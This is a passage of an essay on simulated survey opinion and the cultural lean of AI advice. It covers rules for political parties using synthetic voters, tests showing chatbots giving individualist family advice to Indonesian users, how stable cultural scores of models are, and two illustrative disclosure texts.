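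The Pew Research Center avoids the problem by publishing no simulated opinion. "We only interview real people," says Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, in Pew's *Q&A*. Pew tests simulations "for experimental learning only". Kennedy mentions the errors such tests have found, but her main argument is that polls let people tell their leaders what hardships they face and what they want done, and simulations don't. That would be true even if the model were accurate. It is a strong reason not to present simulated figures as public opinion, but it matters less when a company is choosing which of fifty toothpastes to test.

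Political parties fall somewhere in between, because they often use research that nobody outside the party sees. A party that runs its own simulation has no outside client to inform and may publish nothing. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for parties that want to replace focus groups, the small discussions in which voters talk through an issue or a message. What a party may do depends on its purpose, the cost of being wrong and how firmly the simulation rests on data about real people:

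| What the party wants to do | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand how voters form and defend their views | Human-led groups, whatever the risk |
| Compare messages for internal brainstorming | Prompted personas or simulations based on real data |
| Make a limited, reversible decision | Simulations based on real data, preferably also checked with people |
| Choose paid advertising or targeting | Simulations checked with people, plus human groups or experiments before launch |

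The first row has no exceptions because simulated voters tend to be agreeable, drift from their assigned characters and lose minority views, so they can't show how real people persuade each other. Novelli and colleagues also rule out three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, refining messages meant to keep people from voting, and optimising disinformation. A party must never present simulated findings to outsiders as real public opinion. Within the party, the team that commissions a simulation should not interpret it, because a faction could then keep running simulations until one supports its position.

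The rules are sensible, but they rely too much on simulated message tests. Comparing messages means predicting people's reactions, which simulations have often done badly, as with the populist news story. Adding more data about real people doesn't guarantee better predictions, as Li and Ji found with their climate messages. Parties would do better to consult people before any decision that matters, even a reversible one. The party does this in the example that Novelli and colleagues invent to illustrate their rules. One message does best in the party's simulation, but the party chooses another after three live groups.

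Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, warns in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that if politicians learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it to the public, the artificial opinion can start to shape real opinion. Voters would then have an interest in knowing about a party's private simulations too, but the research codes give them no right to be told.

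### Advice with no visible origin

People who ask a model for advice get far less information than research clients do. Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, argues in Asia Times that a model's fluency makes this worse. A friend of his asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. It replied in perfect Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who ignored his boundaries. The friend noticed that this advice didn't fit Indonesian family life, but Barkin thinks many users wouldn't notice.

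Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. One test used the word *malu*, usually translated as "shame", which in Indonesia also means an awareness of one's place among other people. The models' definitions of *malu* included this social meaning, but when the word came up in a scenario, all three models' answers treated it as a private feeling to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building.

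People can resist a foreign outlook if they recognise it as foreign. Barkin's example is Muslim viewers in northern Nigeria, who know that Bollywood films come from elsewhere and reinterpret them in light of their own values. A chatbot that replies attentively in the user's own language gives no sign of being foreign, so users can mistake its assumptions for common sense.

Barkin doesn't say how many answers he collected, and his claim that models keep a Western worldview in every language is too strong. In the ten-country audit, asking in Hindi brought the advice close to an even balance, even when the request didn't name India. But his point about hidden origins doesn't depend on that claim. If the lean varies by language, users are even less likely to guess which way the advice leans.

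EU law does little to ensure that users learn about a system's cultural limits. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but doesn't require them to mention cultural limits. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, require a system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well it performs for the groups it is meant for. But those instructions go to deployers, not users, and ordinary advice on family matters is not on the list of high-risk uses.

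Developers also publish their intentions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes the aim of not flattening the world's diversity. But an Indonesian user can't learn from that aim whether anyone has tested the model on Indonesian dilemmas.

### What a label could claim

A developer might want to publish a score instead, such as the model's position on the cultural map. That would help only if the score stayed roughly the same when someone repeated the test. Nguyen and Ahmad checked this with the map's ten questions. They asked each of their twelve models the same question ten times with identical wording, and also in 30 versions whose introductions differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they then calculated

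noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5 across repeats and 1.0 across wordings, while different models' average answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. The ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.5 + 1.0)/1.2 = 1.25. Because this is above 1, a single test can't reliably tell this model from a typical one.

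The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a more capable model isn't necessarily steadier. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units on the map, while Tao and colleagues put GPT-4o only 0.20 units from Finland. A label reading "closest to Finland" would imply far more precision than such a test has.

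The ratio is itself limited because it compares noise with the differences between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be high even though all of them were clearly far from Jordan. The results therefore cast less doubt on the models' shared lean towards self-expression than on claims that one model is culturally closer to a country than another.

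Steady answers can also be meaningless. The small Qwen2.5-3B had one of the lowest ratios, but its answers were so secular that they fell outside the area shown on the researchers' map. Refusals are another problem. Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among those that divide cultures most. A score that left out these questions would hide the disagreements users may most need to know about.

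Nguyen and Ahmad recommend publishing the uncertainty around any position, leaving out questions with a ratio above 1, fixing the prompt in advance, and reporting at least one alternative prompt. A label also needs a date, because companies can update their models without notice. Because the whole study was in English, an Indonesian service would have to repeat the test in Indonesian. Even then, the result would describe the model's answers to a questionnaire, and its advice might lean differently. A developer could honestly claim at most a general tendency, backed by tests of the advice itself.

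### Whether a warning helps

An accurate warning is of little use if people ignore it or can't act on it. The evidence so far on whether warnings work comes from writing tasks and is mixed. When Gao and colleagues showed writers a chart of an AI's supposed values, the writers used less of its text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants, either before or after they wrote, that their writing assistant was biased, but these participants' opinions shifted anyway. So information about a model's values can make people rely on it less, but it may not protect them from the influence of what they read.

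Neither experiment involved advice about people's own lives, where a general warning may be even harder to use. A woman who reads that the model "may reflect Western values" still doesn't know which sentence to distrust. She may reject sound advice to see a doctor and accept a careless suggestion to confront her father. It would be more useful to tell her the specific assumption, such as that the decision is hers alone, because she can correct that immediately.

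Warning users to check a model's answers may not protect the company either. Harding and Corney describe a preliminary ruling from May 2026 in which a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources themselves. The ruling is not final, and the case concerned false claims about two publishers, not bad advice.

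### Two sample disclosures

The following texts are illustrations based on the evidence, and no company has published them. In the first, a hypothetical firm sells Wang's simulated Europeans. The date is invented, but the figures come from the study.

> A language model produced these simulated opinions for 30 countries, and no people answered the questions for this project. In March 2026, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) answered in the first person as 685 people from each country, using 20 facts about each person, including their country. It answered on numbered scales without words at the ends, a format that can reverse the ranking of countries. Compared with the European Social Survey of 2023–24, the model tended to rank countries in reverse order on 11 of 42 questions. Its national averages were typically off by almost two points on a scale from 0 to 10, while an average of neighbouring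 countries' real results was off by about half a point. The model's averages were too high in every country, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. The firm has not measured errors by age, religion or ethnicity. These figures are not suitable for comparing such groups or describing individuals.

A buyer who read this might well choose the neighbours' average instead, which is a good reason to require the benchmark. If the firm had corrected its totals with new human answers, it would also have to state how many people it asked and the resulting margin of error. It would still need the warning about individuals, because people with identical profiles can differ widely. Gligorić notes this in *Valid Survey Response Simulations* about the diet data used to test that correction.

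The second text is for an imaginary family-advice service in Indonesia that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the ten-country audit. It has to be short enough to read before a conversation, and it would appear in Indonesian.

> **Before you start**
>
> You are talking to an AI. In a 2026 test, this model and two others usually gave advice that favoured personal choice over family expectations. The test did not include Indonesia, and nobody has checked how this advice works out for people here. You may get different advice if you ask in another language. It may help to say who else is affected by your decision and what could happen if they disagree.

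The service would add a second notice whenever its advice depended on an assumption about the user's family:

> This advice assumes the decision is yours alone. Does anyone else have a say in it? Could you lose your home, income or safety if you refuse?
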